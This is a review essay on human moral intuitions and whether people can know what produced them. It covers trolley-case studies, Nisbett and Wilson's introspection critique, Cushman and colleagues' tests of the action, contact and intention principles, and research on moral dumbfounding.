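# Human moral intuitions and how far people can know what produced them

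## What does it mean to know where a moral judgement came from?

A moral judgement is a verdict that an act, a person or a policy is right, wrong, permissible or forbidden. A moral intuition is a moral judgement that comes to mind without conscious reasoning. People usually have an answer when asked for the reasons behind a judgement, but psychologists have argued since the 1970s about whether such answers describe what produced it.

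Much of the research on moral judgement uses two short stories about a runaway train, which philosophers call trolley cases. In one, Denise is a passenger on the train. Five people are on the track ahead, and she can turn the train onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the other, Frank is standing on a footbridge above the track, next to a heavy man. He can shove the man in front of the train, which will kill the man but stop the train before it reaches the five people. Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, asked visitors to a website whether each act was morally permissible, and 89% said Denise's was, compared with 11% for Frank's.

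Both acts trade one life for five. The two percentages come from different people, because the researchers counted only the first story each visitor saw. Chance decided which story that was, so the two groups should be alike. If they are, at least 78% of people (89 minus 11) would accept Denise's act and reject Frank's. If asked to explain the difference, one of these people may say that she doesn't know, or that killing is wrong, which would also count against Denise's act.

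### What there is to know

This person at least knows her verdict, which is that Frank may not push the man. Hardly anyone disputes that people know their own verdicts.

It is less clear whether she knows the factors. A factor is a feature of a case that changes the judgement when it alone is varied, and the two stories differ in several features. Frank touches his victim, unlike Denise. He also exposes someone to a new threat, while Denise redirects an existing one. Finally, Frank needs the man's body to stop the train, whereas Denise would save the five just as well if the side track were empty. This last difference corresponds to the old principle of double effect, according to which harm intended as a means is worse than equal harm foreseen as a side effect. Any of these features, alone or together, could have produced her two verdicts.

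She might also know the factors but not their weights, meaning how much each counts compared with the others. Perhaps the touching and the using both trouble her, but she doesn't know which troubles her more, or how many people would have to be on the track before she changed her mind.

A further question is whether the factors that produced her judgement justify it. Suppose she learned that the judgement was mostly a response to physical contact. She could reasonably decide that touching someone makes no moral difference in itself and give the judgement up, or she could look for a better reason to keep it. Knowing the cause would help her reconsider the judgement, but whether to keep it is an ethical question that further facts about her psychology would not settle.

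The question "Why is it wrong?" conflates the causes of a judgement with its justifications. A cause is whatever brought the judgement about, and a justification is a consideration that someone offers in its support. A justification may be a good one even if the person thought of it only after making the judgement. She is mistaken about herself only if she believes that it led her to the judgement. Psychologists use the word confabulation for sincerely giving a false or baseless explanation of one's own judgement or choice. The philosopher Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, prefers to define it by the lack of evidence for the explanation rather than by falsehood, since a person with no access to the causes can still name the right one by accident.

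Principles can also be divided into operative and stated ones. An operative principle is a rule that a person's pattern of judgements follows, whether or not she can state it. A stated principle is a rule she gives when asked to justify a judgement. Hauser and colleagues take the idea from linguistics. Speakers of a language follow rules of grammar that most of them could not write down, and moral judgement might work the same way. Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser later compared operative and stated principles directly.

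Saying that a person's verdicts follow a principle may mean only that they fit it. Newell and Shanks, in the critical review *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), describe experiments in which people learn to sort strings of items generated by a hidden rule. People sort well but cannot report the rule. Often they are comparing new strings with ones they remember, which doesn't require unconscious knowledge of the rule. A person's moral verdicts could likewise fit double effect without anything in her head that corresponds to it, and her failure to state the principle would then not be a failure of self-knowledge.

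### Kohlberg's interviews

For a long time moral psychologists made little use of these distinctions. Lawrence Kohlberg, whose theory of moral development dominated the field in the 1970s and 1980s, gave boys and young men moral dilemmas and asked them to explain their answers. In the best known, a man named Heinz steals a drug for his dying wife. The interviewer asked whether he should have done so, and also whether he had a right to the drug, whether he had violated the druggist's rights and what sentence a judge should give him. Crain (1985) explains in *Theories of Development* that Kohlberg sorted children into stages by the reasoning in their replies and did not much care whether they approved of the theft.

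The method assumes that the reasons people give are the reasons they judged by. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science*, Kohlberg took for granted that his participants were reasoning, and wanted to find out what kind of reasoning they used and how good it was. The assumption does no harm in a study of how people argue about morality, which is worth studying, but it matters a great deal in a study of how they judge. At Kohlberg's highest stage, people can defend their decisions with the Kantian principle that one must never treat a person merely as a means. Someone who always rejects Frank's act for that reason but cannot put it into words would get no credit for it.

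### Nisbett and Wilson's challenge

The classic argument against trusting people's stated reasons came from outside moral psychology. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their evaluations, choices and judgements. On this view, people explain a response by judging what would plausibly cause that kind of response, not by remembering the process that produced it. Their explanations will often be right. If a stranger walks up and hits you, you will know why you dislike him, because the true cause is noticeable and plausible. People make mistakes when the true cause is neither noticeable nor plausible.

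Their best-known demonstration was presented as a consumer survey in a shop. Fifty-two passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row, said which was the best quality, and then explained their choice. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about position directly, virtually everyone denied that it had played any part, usually "with a worried glance at the interviewer".

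In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which the experimenters had chosen to bring particular answers to mind later. Students who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the word pairs raised the frequency of the target answers from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had given an answer, the students said things like "My mother uses Tide" and almost never mentioned the word pairs, though nearly all could remember them.

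Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in their evidence. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they added that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. And a factor can make a difference without being the main cause. For example, if 10% of students in the Tide experiment would have given the target answer anyway, then the word pairs made no difference to about half of those who gave it, and "My mother uses Tide" may have been the correct explanation for them. The experiment shows that the group as a whole under-reported an influence, but not which students were mistaken.

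### What the critics said

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978. According to their abstract, reproduced on PhilArchive, they argued that Nisbett and Wilson used unsuitable statistical tests, defined causality wrongly, and made an argument that no evidence could refute. The last objection has some force, because if accurate reports count as lucky applications of a general theory and inaccurate ones as unlucky applications, accuracy alone can never count against Nisbett and Wilson's view.

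Smith and Miller also raised a specific objection to the stocking study, and Newell and Shanks develop it. The shoppers examined the pairs one at a time from left to right. Suppose each followed the rule "prefer the present pair if it is no worse than the last one". Because the stockings were identical, each shopper would choose the right-most pair. A shopper who gave "quality" as her reason would be correct, because she was comparing quality, and position would matter only because it fixed the order of inspection. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that person's choice.

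This seems right as far as it goes, but the shopper still doesn't know that she would have praised a different pair if she had started from the other end, and she would probably like to know that. Bortolotti illustrates the ambiguity with three imaginary shoppers who all say they chose the right-most pair because it was the brightest. Sylvia believed it was the brightest and chose it for that reason, so her explanation is accurate even though her belief about the stockings is false. Roberto was influenced by position and came up with the brightness afterwards, so he is confabulating. Swati was also influenced by position, but she took the question as a request for a justification and wasn't trying to describe how she had chosen. Bortolotti thinks Roberto's case is the most plausible reading of the experiment, but the shoppers' answer is consistent with all three. The answer "Because it's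 murder", given about Frank, can be read in the same three ways.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a more recent defence of introspection, argues that sceptics have mistaken what introspection is supposed to reveal. On its account, introspection reveals the deciding itself, but the stocking study tested whether people knew what caused their decision. This argument may well save introspection as philosophers understand it, but it is less help to someone who is asked the trolley question and wants to know what caused their judgement.

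In the most influential reply, *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) proposed that people can reliably report information that they attended to and that is still in short-term memory, the small store that holds what a person is thinking about at the moment. A few seconds of other mental work can clear that store. People then have to search long-term memory, which is less complete, and if they never attended to the information, they can only infer it. Reports made by thinking aloud during a task do well by this standard. In one card-sorting experiment, the reasons people gave matched where they put the card on all but 2 of 1,962 trials.

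Nisbett and Wilson's participants, by contrast, mostly answered afterwards, and often to questions they could not answer from memory. One experimenter asked a man why he had tolerated more electric shock than average. The man had no memory of the other participants' behaviour, so he had to theorise. Ericsson and Simon raise the same objection to every study that compares groups, because participants cannot remember why they acted differently from people they never met.

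Ericsson and Simon also reexamined an older experiment that Nisbett and Wilson had relied on. In 1931 Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion. Most then solved the problem within a minute, but fewer than a third mentioned the hint. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who did not mention it had described the solution as arriving in a single step.

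The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, what they feel and plan, and the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon accept that people infer when they have none of these to report. An intuition, by definition, arrives without conscious intermediate steps. A person may well remember noticing that Frank would have to touch the man, but she will not remember weighing this against five lives if she never consciously did so. The question "Why do you judge Frank more harshly than Denise?" may be about a comparison that she never made until she heard it. So although Ericsson and Simon's reply does the most to restore confidence in verbal reports, it gives little support to people's explanations of their moral intuitions.

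### Being right without looking inward

A person could arrive at a true account of her own judgement in three ways. One is introspection, a way of learning about her own mental processes that no outside observer can use. The other two are forms of self-inference, in which she works out her reasons much as an observer would. She can infer them from her own behaviour, if she notices that she objects whenever someone in a story gets pushed, or from general theories about people, such as the belief that most recoil from violence. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, compare introspection to hearing a song in your head, and inference to concluding that a song must be there because you have been humming it.

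All three routes can lead to the same correct report, so an accurate report does not by itself prove introspection. In Maier's experiment, some participants saw a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, before they saw the useful one. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the other had helped. A twirling weight looks more like something that would suggest a pendulum than the useful hint did. Nisbett and Wilson infer that even the people who correctly named the real hint may have been picking the one that seemed most likely.

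In an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, women read a long job application in which the experimenters had varied five details, among them the applicant's academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They then rated her intelligence and said how each detail had affected the rating. Their reports correlated .94 with the actual effects, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the correlation was .98 for people who had never seen the application and only said how such details would affect them. When the readers rated how much they liked the applicant, their reports correlated −.31 with the actual effects. Each correlation rests on average effects for only five details, so the exact values deserve little weight. Nisbett and Wilson concluded from the experiment that a report is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than what an informed observer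 would say. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, a 2025 paper on whether people can train their introspection, accepts the same standard. Newell and Shanks think that later studies have met it, since in several of them people's reports were more accurate than observers'.

### What a test needs

Any test of self-knowledge therefore has to begin by finding out what drove the judgement without relying on what the person says about it. Experimenters can change one feature of a case and see whether verdicts differ between randomly assigned groups. If they do, the feature influenced judgements in the group as a whole. To learn about an individual, experimenters can give her many cases that vary in several features and calculate from her answers how much each feature counted. Morris and colleagues do this with ordinary choices, then compare the result with each person's own account.

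Her account can be checked only then, and the questioning can still go wrong. Newell and Shanks set four conditions for it. Her answers should not depend on extraneous pressures, such as the wish to look sensible. The question should be about the information she actually used, a condition they think the stocking study failed. She should be asked during the judgement or straight after it, with the same cues in front of her as when she judged. If her account doesn't match what moved her under those conditions, that is good evidence that she does not know it. A match shows that she knows, but how she knows remains open until someone tests whether an observer could have given the same answer.

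The Denise and Frank stories, as they stand, fail at the first step. If a woman says she condemns Frank because he lays hands on the man, nobody can tell whether she is right, because the stories also differ in who was already under threat and what purpose the death serves. Testing her explanation would need a pair of stories that differ only in whether the man is touched.

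## Can people state the principles that their judgements about harm follow?

In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (2006), Cushman, Young and Hauser wrote 18 pairs of stories, each pair differing in a single feature, and asked people to judge the stories and then explain their verdicts. The pairs tested three principles:

- The action principle: causing harm by acting is worse than causing equal harm by failing to act.
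- The intention principle, their name for double effect: harm as a means is worse than equal harm as a side effect.
- The contact principle: using physical contact to harm someone is worse than doing equal harm without contact.

By a principle they mean only a factor that consistently changes judgements, and they make no assumption about what goes on in people's heads.

### Evan, Jeff, Frank and Dennis

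Four of the stories show how the pairs work. In each, a boxcar is rolling towards five people. Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of the boxcar, and the man's body slows it enough to save the five. Frank does the same by pushing the man off. Jeff could pull a lever to stop the man from falling, but he doesn't, so that the man's body will slow the boxcar. Dennis pulls a lever that sends the boxcar onto a side track, and the same lever drops a man off a footbridge onto that track, where the boxcar hits him.

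Evan's story can be paired with Jeff's, Frank's and Dennis's to test a different principle each time. Evan and Jeff both want the man's body in the way and neither touches him, but Evan causes the fall and Jeff allows it, so the pair tests the action principle. Frank touches the man and Evan doesn't, so that pair tests the contact principle. Evan and Dennis both pull a lever that drops a man to his death, but Evan needs the body to slow the boxcar, whereas Dennis's plan would work just as well if nobody fell, so their pair tests the intention principle. The pairs aren't perfectly matched, since Dennis also redirects the boxcar and Frank's push takes physical force as well as contact, but they are matched much more closely than Denise and Frank are.

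The researchers analysed the answers of 332 visitors to their website, whose average age was 37. A quarter of them had some formal education in moral philosophy. Each read 32 stories, including two controls, and rated the main character's action on a scale from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). The researchers excluded anyone who approved of five deaths that could have been avoided without sacrificing anything, and anyone who finished a story in under four seconds.

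In 17 of the 18 pairs, the ratings differed significantly in the predicted direction. The remaining pair, which tested contact, differed in the same direction but not significantly. Among the boxcar stories, participants rated Evan's act 0.70 points less permissible than Jeff's omission, 0.50 points less permissible than Dennis's act and 1.07 points more permissible than Frank's push. The average difference across the six pairs for each principle was 0.89 points for action, 0.47 for contact and 0.46 for intention. These effects are modest on a seven-point scale.

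### What people said about their own ratings

After rating the stories, participants justified their ratings for up to five pairs. They saw the two stories in each pair side by side, with a reminder of which one they had rated more permissible. The researchers asked only about pairs that a participant had rated in line with the principle. They received 591 justifications and discarded 65 from people who had misunderstood the task or a story, or had written nonsense.

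Cushman and a colleague coded the remaining 526, and Young broke ties. A justification was sufficient if it mentioned a factual difference between the stories that could account for the ratings, and at least implied that this difference was the reason. It did not have to be the difference the researchers had in mind, although in 95% of cases it was. A justification failed if the person gave a principle that didn't fit their own ratings. The coders also noted when people said they were unsure how to justify the ratings, when they denied that there was any moral difference between the stories, and when they gave an alternative explanation. The last category covered people who added facts to the story or said they had made a mistake, such as clicking the wrong button. One answer could fall into several categories.

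| | Action | Contact | Intention | Agreement between coders (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference in rating | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.46 | |
| Sufficient | 81% | 60% | 32% | .77 |
| Failed | 6% | 10% | 16% | .32 |
| Uncertain | 5% | 4% | 22% | .78 |
| Denied a difference | 2% | 13% | 17% | .67 |
| Alternative explanation | 10% | 32% | 29% | .69 |

Four in five justifications for the action pairs were sufficient. The standard was not demanding, since someone could meet it by writing that Evan killed the man and Jeff only let him die, without being able to say why that should matter. (Jonathan Haidt pressed people on that kind of question in earlier interviews.) Still, most people could evidently put the action principle into words.

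For the intention pairs the share was under a third, and in more than a fifth of the justifications people admitted that they did not know how to justify their ratings. Cushman and colleagues conclude that the intention principle plays a role in judgement as knowledge that is unconscious, "or at least inexpressible". The qualification is sensible because the experiment measured only what people wrote.

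### A principle that people name and then disown

Most people could also name physical contact, and hardly any had nothing to say. But they seemed less happy with contact as a justification than with action. They denied a moral difference in 13% of the contact justifications, compared with 2% for action, and offered an alternative explanation in almost a third. One participant wrote of being "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive than the man-pushing".

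In this third kind of result, the person correctly identifies the factor and then rejects it as a reason. If she had consciously reasoned from a rule against physical contact, it would be odd for her to drop the rule a few minutes later. Cushman and colleagues think it more likely that contact influenced her intuitively. On this account, when she later saw the two stories side by side, she correctly inferred that the pushing had made her judge them differently, and then decided that it shouldn't have.

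The argument is plausible but not conclusive. People also abandon reasons they consciously relied on, especially when asked to defend them, and only about one in eight contact justifications involved outright denial. The researchers accept that they cannot definitively rule out conscious reasoning here.

If their explanation is right and people can reconstruct the contact principle by comparing two texts, people can presumably reconstruct the action principle in the same way. The 81% would then show only that people recognise the action principle and are content to endorse it. Cushman and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe their method as better at rejecting a role for conscious reasoning than at supporting one.

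The researchers speculate that the intention principle's factors are less noticeable, which would explain why people didn't reconstruct it too. The scenario explicitly describes a push, but the reader has to work out whether the plan would succeed without the man's body.

### Ned and Oscar

Hauser and colleagues had collected justifications for a larger contrast, from people who accepted Denise's turning the train but rejected Frank's shoving the man. The coders counted a justification as sufficient if it gave any factual difference between the stories as the basis of the judgement. The stories differ in several ways, yet 70% of the usable justifications were insufficient. Some people wrote that it was a gut feeling. Others said that death was inevitable in one story and not in the other, without explaining why. Still others cited the five lives when defending Denise and the wrongness of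 killing when condemning Frank, although applying either reason to both stories would reverse one of the verdicts.

The researchers wrote a more closely matched pair of stories to isolate double effect. Ned and Oscar can each throw a switch that temporarily turns a train onto a side track, where something heavy will slow it down and give five men time to escape. In Ned's story the heavy thing is a man, while in Oscar's it is an object that a man happens to be standing in front of. Both characters redirect an existing threat without touching anyone. Among people who saw the relevant story first, 72% said Oscar's act was permissible and 56% said Ned's was.

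So double effect seems to make a difference even without contact. But the gap is 16 percentage points, compared with 78 between Denise and Frank, which suggests most of the larger gap comes from something else or a combination of features.

When people saw both stories in one session, only 5.8% gave different verdicts, perhaps because the texts were so alike that people wanted to be consistent. The researchers therefore wrote to people who had seen one of the stories and had either rejected Ned's act or accepted Oscar's, and asked them about the other. The second judgement came an average of 20 weeks after the first. Of the 207 who replied, 68 accepted Oscar's act and rejected Ned's. The coders could use only 23 of their justifications, and 20 of those were insufficient. With so few, the researchers could say only that between 2% and 34% of such people would give a sufficient justification.

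Exposure to moral philosophy helped somewhat. In the Denise and Frank comparison, 41% of people who had read moral philosophy gave a sufficient justification, compared with 27% of the rest, so most people in both groups failed. Those who had read moral philosophy also showed a larger gap between their verdicts on Ned and Oscar (53% against 78%, or 25 points) than those who hadn't (13 points). Some of them may have learned double effect and applied it deliberately. But the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups in how many individuals gave Ned and Oscar different verdicts.

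Every group that Hauser and colleagues could test, by nationality, religion, education, age and sex, was more willing to accept Denise's act than Frank's. The researchers also argue that if people reasoned from consciously held principles, groups with different beliefs and education should differ more. This is weaker evidence than the justifications, because people from many backgrounds could consciously share a rule against pushing someone to his death, and the sample was mostly American and entirely English-speaking.

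### The answers that the coders left out

The 70% figure covers only some of the people who answered. Of 597 justifications for Denise and Frank, the researchers excluded 267 because they were blank or added assumptions to the story. That left 330, of which about 99 (30%) were sufficient. If none of the excluded people could have given a sufficient justification, the share who could would be 99 out of 597, or 17%. If all of them could have, it would be 366 out of 597, or 61%. For Ned and Oscar, the same calculation gives a range of 3 to 48 out of 68, or 4% to 71%.

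Where the true share falls in the range depends on why people added assumptions. Hauser and colleagues suspect that people did so because they could not explain their verdicts, which would put the share near the bottom. This may be right in many cases. But one assumption was that a man's body cannot stop a train. Someone who believes this thinks that Frank would kill a sixth person without saving the other five. If that is why she condemned him, she knows what her reason was. Because she didn't accept the story as told, her verdict is no evidence that she follows double effect.

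The 2006 experiment is stronger on this point because the researchers discarded only 65 of 591 justifications and gave people who added facts their own category instead of excluding them from the total.

The question was also clearer in the 2006 study. In the earlier study, participants saw their two verdicts again and justified them. Someone who justified each verdict separately could write "it saves five" for Denise and "it's murder" for Frank. That would be a reasonable reading of the question, but the coders would have marked the answer insufficient. In 2006, participants had to justify the pattern of their verdicts, with the two texts side by side. This may partly explain why 60% could point to contact alone in 2006, while only 30% in the earlier study could point to any of several differences between Denise and Frank.

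### Some mistakes may be real

People don't always give the same thing the same rating. A participant who sees no difference between Evan and Dennis might still give one a 3 and the other a 4 if a dozen other stories separate them. If the difference happens to go the predicted way, the researchers ask her to justify it. She would then be correct to answer "I must have made a mistake", and it would be wrong to treat that answer as confabulation.

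This is quite possible for the intention pairs. In one of them, about a shark, the average difference was 0.30 points and the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals varied, was 1.77. If the differences followed a bell curve, about 57% of people would lean in the predicted direction and 43% in the other. This is only an illustration, because the real ratings include many ties, but a small average effect can occur alongside a lot of variation that may not mean anything. Only people whose ratings differed in the predicted direction had to explain their judgements.

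Cushman and colleagues checked for this problem in two ways. First, they reasoned that if people who gave alternative explanations were merely reporting slips, such explanations should be equally common for all three principles. People gave them for 5% of the action pairs they judged and 9% of both the intention and contact pairs. Cushman and colleagues add that the stories cannot explain the difference, since several of them, like Evan's, were used in more than one kind of pair.

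This check is weaker than it looks. A slip creates a false difference only in people whose judgements would not otherwise differ, and there will be more of these people when a principle has a weaker effect. The action principle had about twice the effect of the other two, so slips could also produce a pattern of 5%, 9% and 9%.

In the second, better check, the researchers compared the 18 pairs instead of the individual justifications and adjusted for the difference between the ratings in each pair. The three principles still differed in all five categories.

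A comparison in the table supports the same conclusion. Contact and intention had almost the same average effect on ratings, so slips should have been about equally common for both. Alternative explanations were about equally common, at 32% and 29%, which is a reason to take many of them at face value. But sufficient justifications were nearly twice as common for contact as for intention, and uncertainty was more than five times as common for intention as for contact. Random variation in the ratings does not explain these differences. There is therefore good evidence that people have trouble stating the intention principle, but weaker evidence that they confabulate when they fail.

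The results for failed justifications deserve little weight. The two coders agreed on 89% of answers, but mainly because such justifications are rare and both coders usually said no. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only .32. The researchers urge caution about this category, yet they later cite the "high rate of failed justifications" against Kohlberg's assumption that people judge by the reasons they give. The low share of sufficient justifications would have been stronger evidence, because the coders agreed well on that category.

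### Not saying and not knowing

People may also know more than they manage to write. The intention principle is hard to put into words, and someone who senses that Evan is using the man might write that it "feels more like murder" and get no credit. Others may have forgotten a reason they were once conscious of. The website showed people the stories again, as Newell and Shanks would want, but participants had read 32 of them by the time they explained any, and the re-contacted group in the 2007 study was explaining one verdict from months earlier.

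Hauser and colleagues concede that people might do better at stating their principles if they had more time or a list to choose from. But they say that nobody hurried the participants, and that picking a principle from a list might only be a way of rationalising a judgement already made.

Other researchers have given participants a similar list of considerations. Ziano, Wang and colleagues (*Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, 2021) repeated part of a 2002 study by Edward Royzman and Jonathan Baron with 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 American online workers. In one scenario, an official who wants to stop a former alcoholic from getting the next available liver can either lower the man's priority score by 20 points or raise everyone else's by 20. Participants tended to think the direct method, lowering his score, was worse, though the effect was smaller than in the original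 study. Participants also compared the two methods on five considerations, including directness and intent, and said whether each one made a method more immoral.

People's verdicts correlated with the considerations they counted as reasons. Across the two samples and two scenarios, answers about intent correlated between .32 and .69 with the moral ratings when people treated intent as a reason, and between −.20 and .17 when they did not. For directness, the correlations were .53 to .63 and −.06 to .19. So people who may struggle to state a principle can still connect intent with their judgement once someone mentions it. This weakens the claim that people have no access to such factors. But they could have chosen reasons to suit a verdict they had already reached, so the correlations don't show that intent produced the verdict. Ziano and colleagues note that their evidence is correlational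 and suggest experiments that vary intent directly.

### Later tests of the principles

Everything so far assumes that judgements follow the three principles. The misconduct case against Hauser does not involve either paper, since the official findings quoted in Retraction Watch's *Former Harvard psychology prof Marc Hauser committed misconduct in four NIH grants* (2012) concern other work, including fabricated data in a 2002 paper on tamarin monkeys.

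Klein and colleagues (2018) replicated both of the 2007 contrasts in much larger samples as part of *Many Labs 2*, a project that repeated well-known psychology experiments at many sites. They found that 71% of people accepted Denise's act and 17% accepted Frank's, while 64% accepted Oscar's and 53% accepted Ned's. Both gaps were smaller than the original ones. Many participants already knew the trolley problem. The gap between Denise and Frank was somewhat smaller among them than among other participants, but familiarity made no clear difference for Ned and Oscar.

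The evidence for double effect looks weaker when the harm involves no personal contact. Feltz and May (2017), in *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition*, combined 101 studies with 24,058 participants. When separate groups rated the two kinds of case, they judged harm as a means worse than harm as a side effect by 0.99 standard deviations if it involved personal contact and by 0.41 if it did not. Some studies of stories like Ned's and Oscar's found no gap. In one, 89% of participants accepted both acts, and in another 77% did. Feltz and May still conclude that the distinction has a small effect on its own, which some studies were too small to detect.

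The effect of whether a harm is a means or a side effect isn't always small. *To beckon or not to beckon* (McHugh, Francis and colleagues, 2024) used stories in which the main character only gestures and nobody touches the man who dies. In one, you can wave five workers off the track, but another man will see you, step onto it and die. In another, you can beckon a large man onto the track so that his body stops the trolley. Other versions swapped the two gestures to test whether people object to beckoning as such. The 305 students in the first study did not care which gesture was used, but they cared a great deal whether the man's death was a means or a side effect. A second study, whose plan the journal reviewed in advance, found that personal force and double effect both influenced judgements.

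Most of these studies had Western participants. For *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) collected answers from 27,502 people in 45 countries. In Eastern, Southern and Western countries, people judged the act less acceptable when it involved personal force, meaning that the character had to use his own physical effort to kill the victim. They also judged it less acceptable when it harmed someone as a means. In the Western countries, personal force mattered more when the harm was also a means. The evidence for this combined effect was inconclusive in the Eastern countries, and in the Southern ones it depended on the story and on which participants the researchers included. The planned analysis excluded 81% of participants, often because they already knew such dilemmas. Including everyone changed little, except that it strengthened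 the evidence for the combined effect in one Eastern comparison.

These later studies support the verdicts, but the claim that people cannot state the intention principle still rests largely on the two original papers, whose authors did most of the coding themselves. The later results also make it less clear what a correct explanation would be. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the difference between acts and omissions affects moral judgements mainly through judgements about who caused the harm, while the difference between means and side effects works through judgements about what the person intended. If so, people may have no moral rule about means and side effects as such. They may see Evan as intending the death and Dennis as not intending it, and condemn the intended harm more. Someone who wrote "Evan meant to kill him" would then have explained her judgement quite well without mentioning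 means or side effects.

The contact principle has a similar difficulty. Feltz and May consider several explanations for why double effect is stronger when there is contact. Contact may only help people notice that Frank is using the man, much as opening your eyes helps you see that something is red without being a reason to think it is. If so, a person who says she condemns Frank because he laid hands on the man has named what drew her attention but not what she objected to. Or people may react to the combination of physical contact and using someone as a means, in which case she has named only half of what she objected to. Her justification would have counted as sufficient under either explanation.

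## Do people condemn acts they can give no reason against?

Unlike Cushman and colleagues, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*, argued with the justifications that participants gave. They told students about acts that seemed to give no grounds for objection, rebutted any objections the students raised, and checked whether the students changed their verdicts. They called the result moral dumbfounding, which means keeping a moral judgement while failing to give a reason for it.

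### Julie and Mark

In the best-known story, Julie and Mark are college-age siblings on holiday in France who decide it would be interesting to have sex. She is already taking birth control pills, and he uses a condom. They both enjoy it, decide not to do it again and keep it secret, which makes them feel closer. In another story, a woman who works in a pathology lab takes home a piece of a donated body, cooks it and eats it. The researchers wrote both stories so that nobody would be harmed, because harm is the usual reason Western students give for condemning something.

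For comparison, they used Kohlberg's story about Heinz, which they expected to encourage reasoning. Two further tasks had nothing to do with morality. One was to drink juice after the experimenter had dipped a sterilised cockroach in it. The other was to accept two dollars for signing a paper that sold the student's soul to the experimenter, with a note at the bottom that it was not a binding contract.

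An interviewer asked students for a verdict and their reasons, then argued the other side. His main replies to those who condemned Julie and Mark were that no harm was done and that an act can be disgusting without being wrong. At first 20% of the students said the siblings' act was OK, and by the end 32% did.

The researchers noted when students made "unsupported declarations", such as "It's just wrong to do that!", and when they said they could not explain their views. According to a set of lecture notes also called *Moral Dumbfounding*, which quotes the 2000 report at length, students did both least often for Heinz and significantly more often for the incest story. They also more often said they could not explain their views on the cannibalism and the sale of the soul than on Heinz.

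The evidence for this famous finding is thin. The study had about 30 participants, all from one American university, so the rise from 20% to 32% amounts to roughly four people. The psychology department at Lund University issued the report in its own series, and it never appeared in a journal. Haidt nevertheless used it prominently in 2001 to support his social intuitionist model, which holds that moral judgements come from intuitions and that reasoning usually follows. McHugh (2018) points out in *It's wrong but I can't explain why!* that this study was for a long time the only direct evidence for dumbfounding.

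### Did the students believe the story?

The design only works if participants accept that nobody is harmed. In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) asked 24 students to rate the believability of the story's assurances from 0 to 100. The students readily believed that the siblings would keep their secret (83 on average), but not that the relationship would be unaffected (25) or that nobody would suffer bad consequences (20). Every student rated at least one assurance below 40.

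Someone who thinks Julie and Mark will damage their relationship has an ordinary reason to condemn them. To find out why she might then say she has no reason, Royzman and colleagues interviewed 28 other students, 21 of whom condemned the act. These students chose their reasons from a list of five, all about harm, and could add their own. The interviewer then listed the precautions the siblings had taken, said to take it as given that no harm had occurred or would occur, and asked for reasons again.

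The students showed the usual signs of being dumbfounded. Nobody changed their verdict, but the average number of listed reasons fell from 2.04 to 0.28, and 15 of the 21 at some point chose a statement that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong.

Yet when the interviewer asked what they believed, all 21 said they could not believe that there would be no bad consequences, and 19 could not believe that the relationship would be unaffected. They still held the beliefs behind the reasons they had dropped. When the interviewer pointed out this inconsistency, most said they had felt pressured or thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible. About a third could not explain it.

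Ten students had also said that the act broke a moral rule, an objection that applies even if the act harms no one. Seven of them still said they were dumbfounded. Royzman and colleagues conclude that the interview greatly affected what people were willing to say but hardly what they believed.

This is a convincing account of how such an interview can mislead, but it is hard to know whether the original students faced the same pressure, because the 2000 report does not give the interviewer's exact words. The students' beliefs about harm may also not be the reason they condemned the act. Five of the seven who did not condemn it also could not believe that there would be no bad consequences. Only one of the seven had doubts about the siblings' relationship, so those doubts separated the students who condemned the act from those who did not much better.

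Those doubts could themselves be a result of the judgement. Royzman and colleagues accept that people who think an act is wrong may quickly infer that it does harm. In their view such people still aren't dumbfounded, because a person who sincerely expects harm has a reason, however she came to expect it. But if she expects harm only because she already condemns the act, that expectation did not produce her judgement, and she would be mistaken to say that it did.

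### From 53 students to one

In their third study, Royzman and colleagues tried to count how many people really lack a reason. Of 53 students, 36 (68%) said that the siblings' act was not OK. Four weeks later, the students said whether they believed the assurances about harm. They also said whether they thought breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong in itself or only if it harms someone. The researchers counted students as lacking a reason only if they believed the assurances and thought that harmless norm-breaking was acceptable.

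Fourteen students met both conditions, and four of them had condemned the act. The researchers interviewed these four and pointed out the inconsistency. One withdrew her verdict, and another gave up the principle that harmless norm-breaking is acceptable. A third said he had only been reporting what society thinks. The fourth kept his verdict and did not resolve the inconsistency. Royzman and colleagues put the rate of dumbfounding at 1 in 53, or 1.9%, which is not significantly different from zero.

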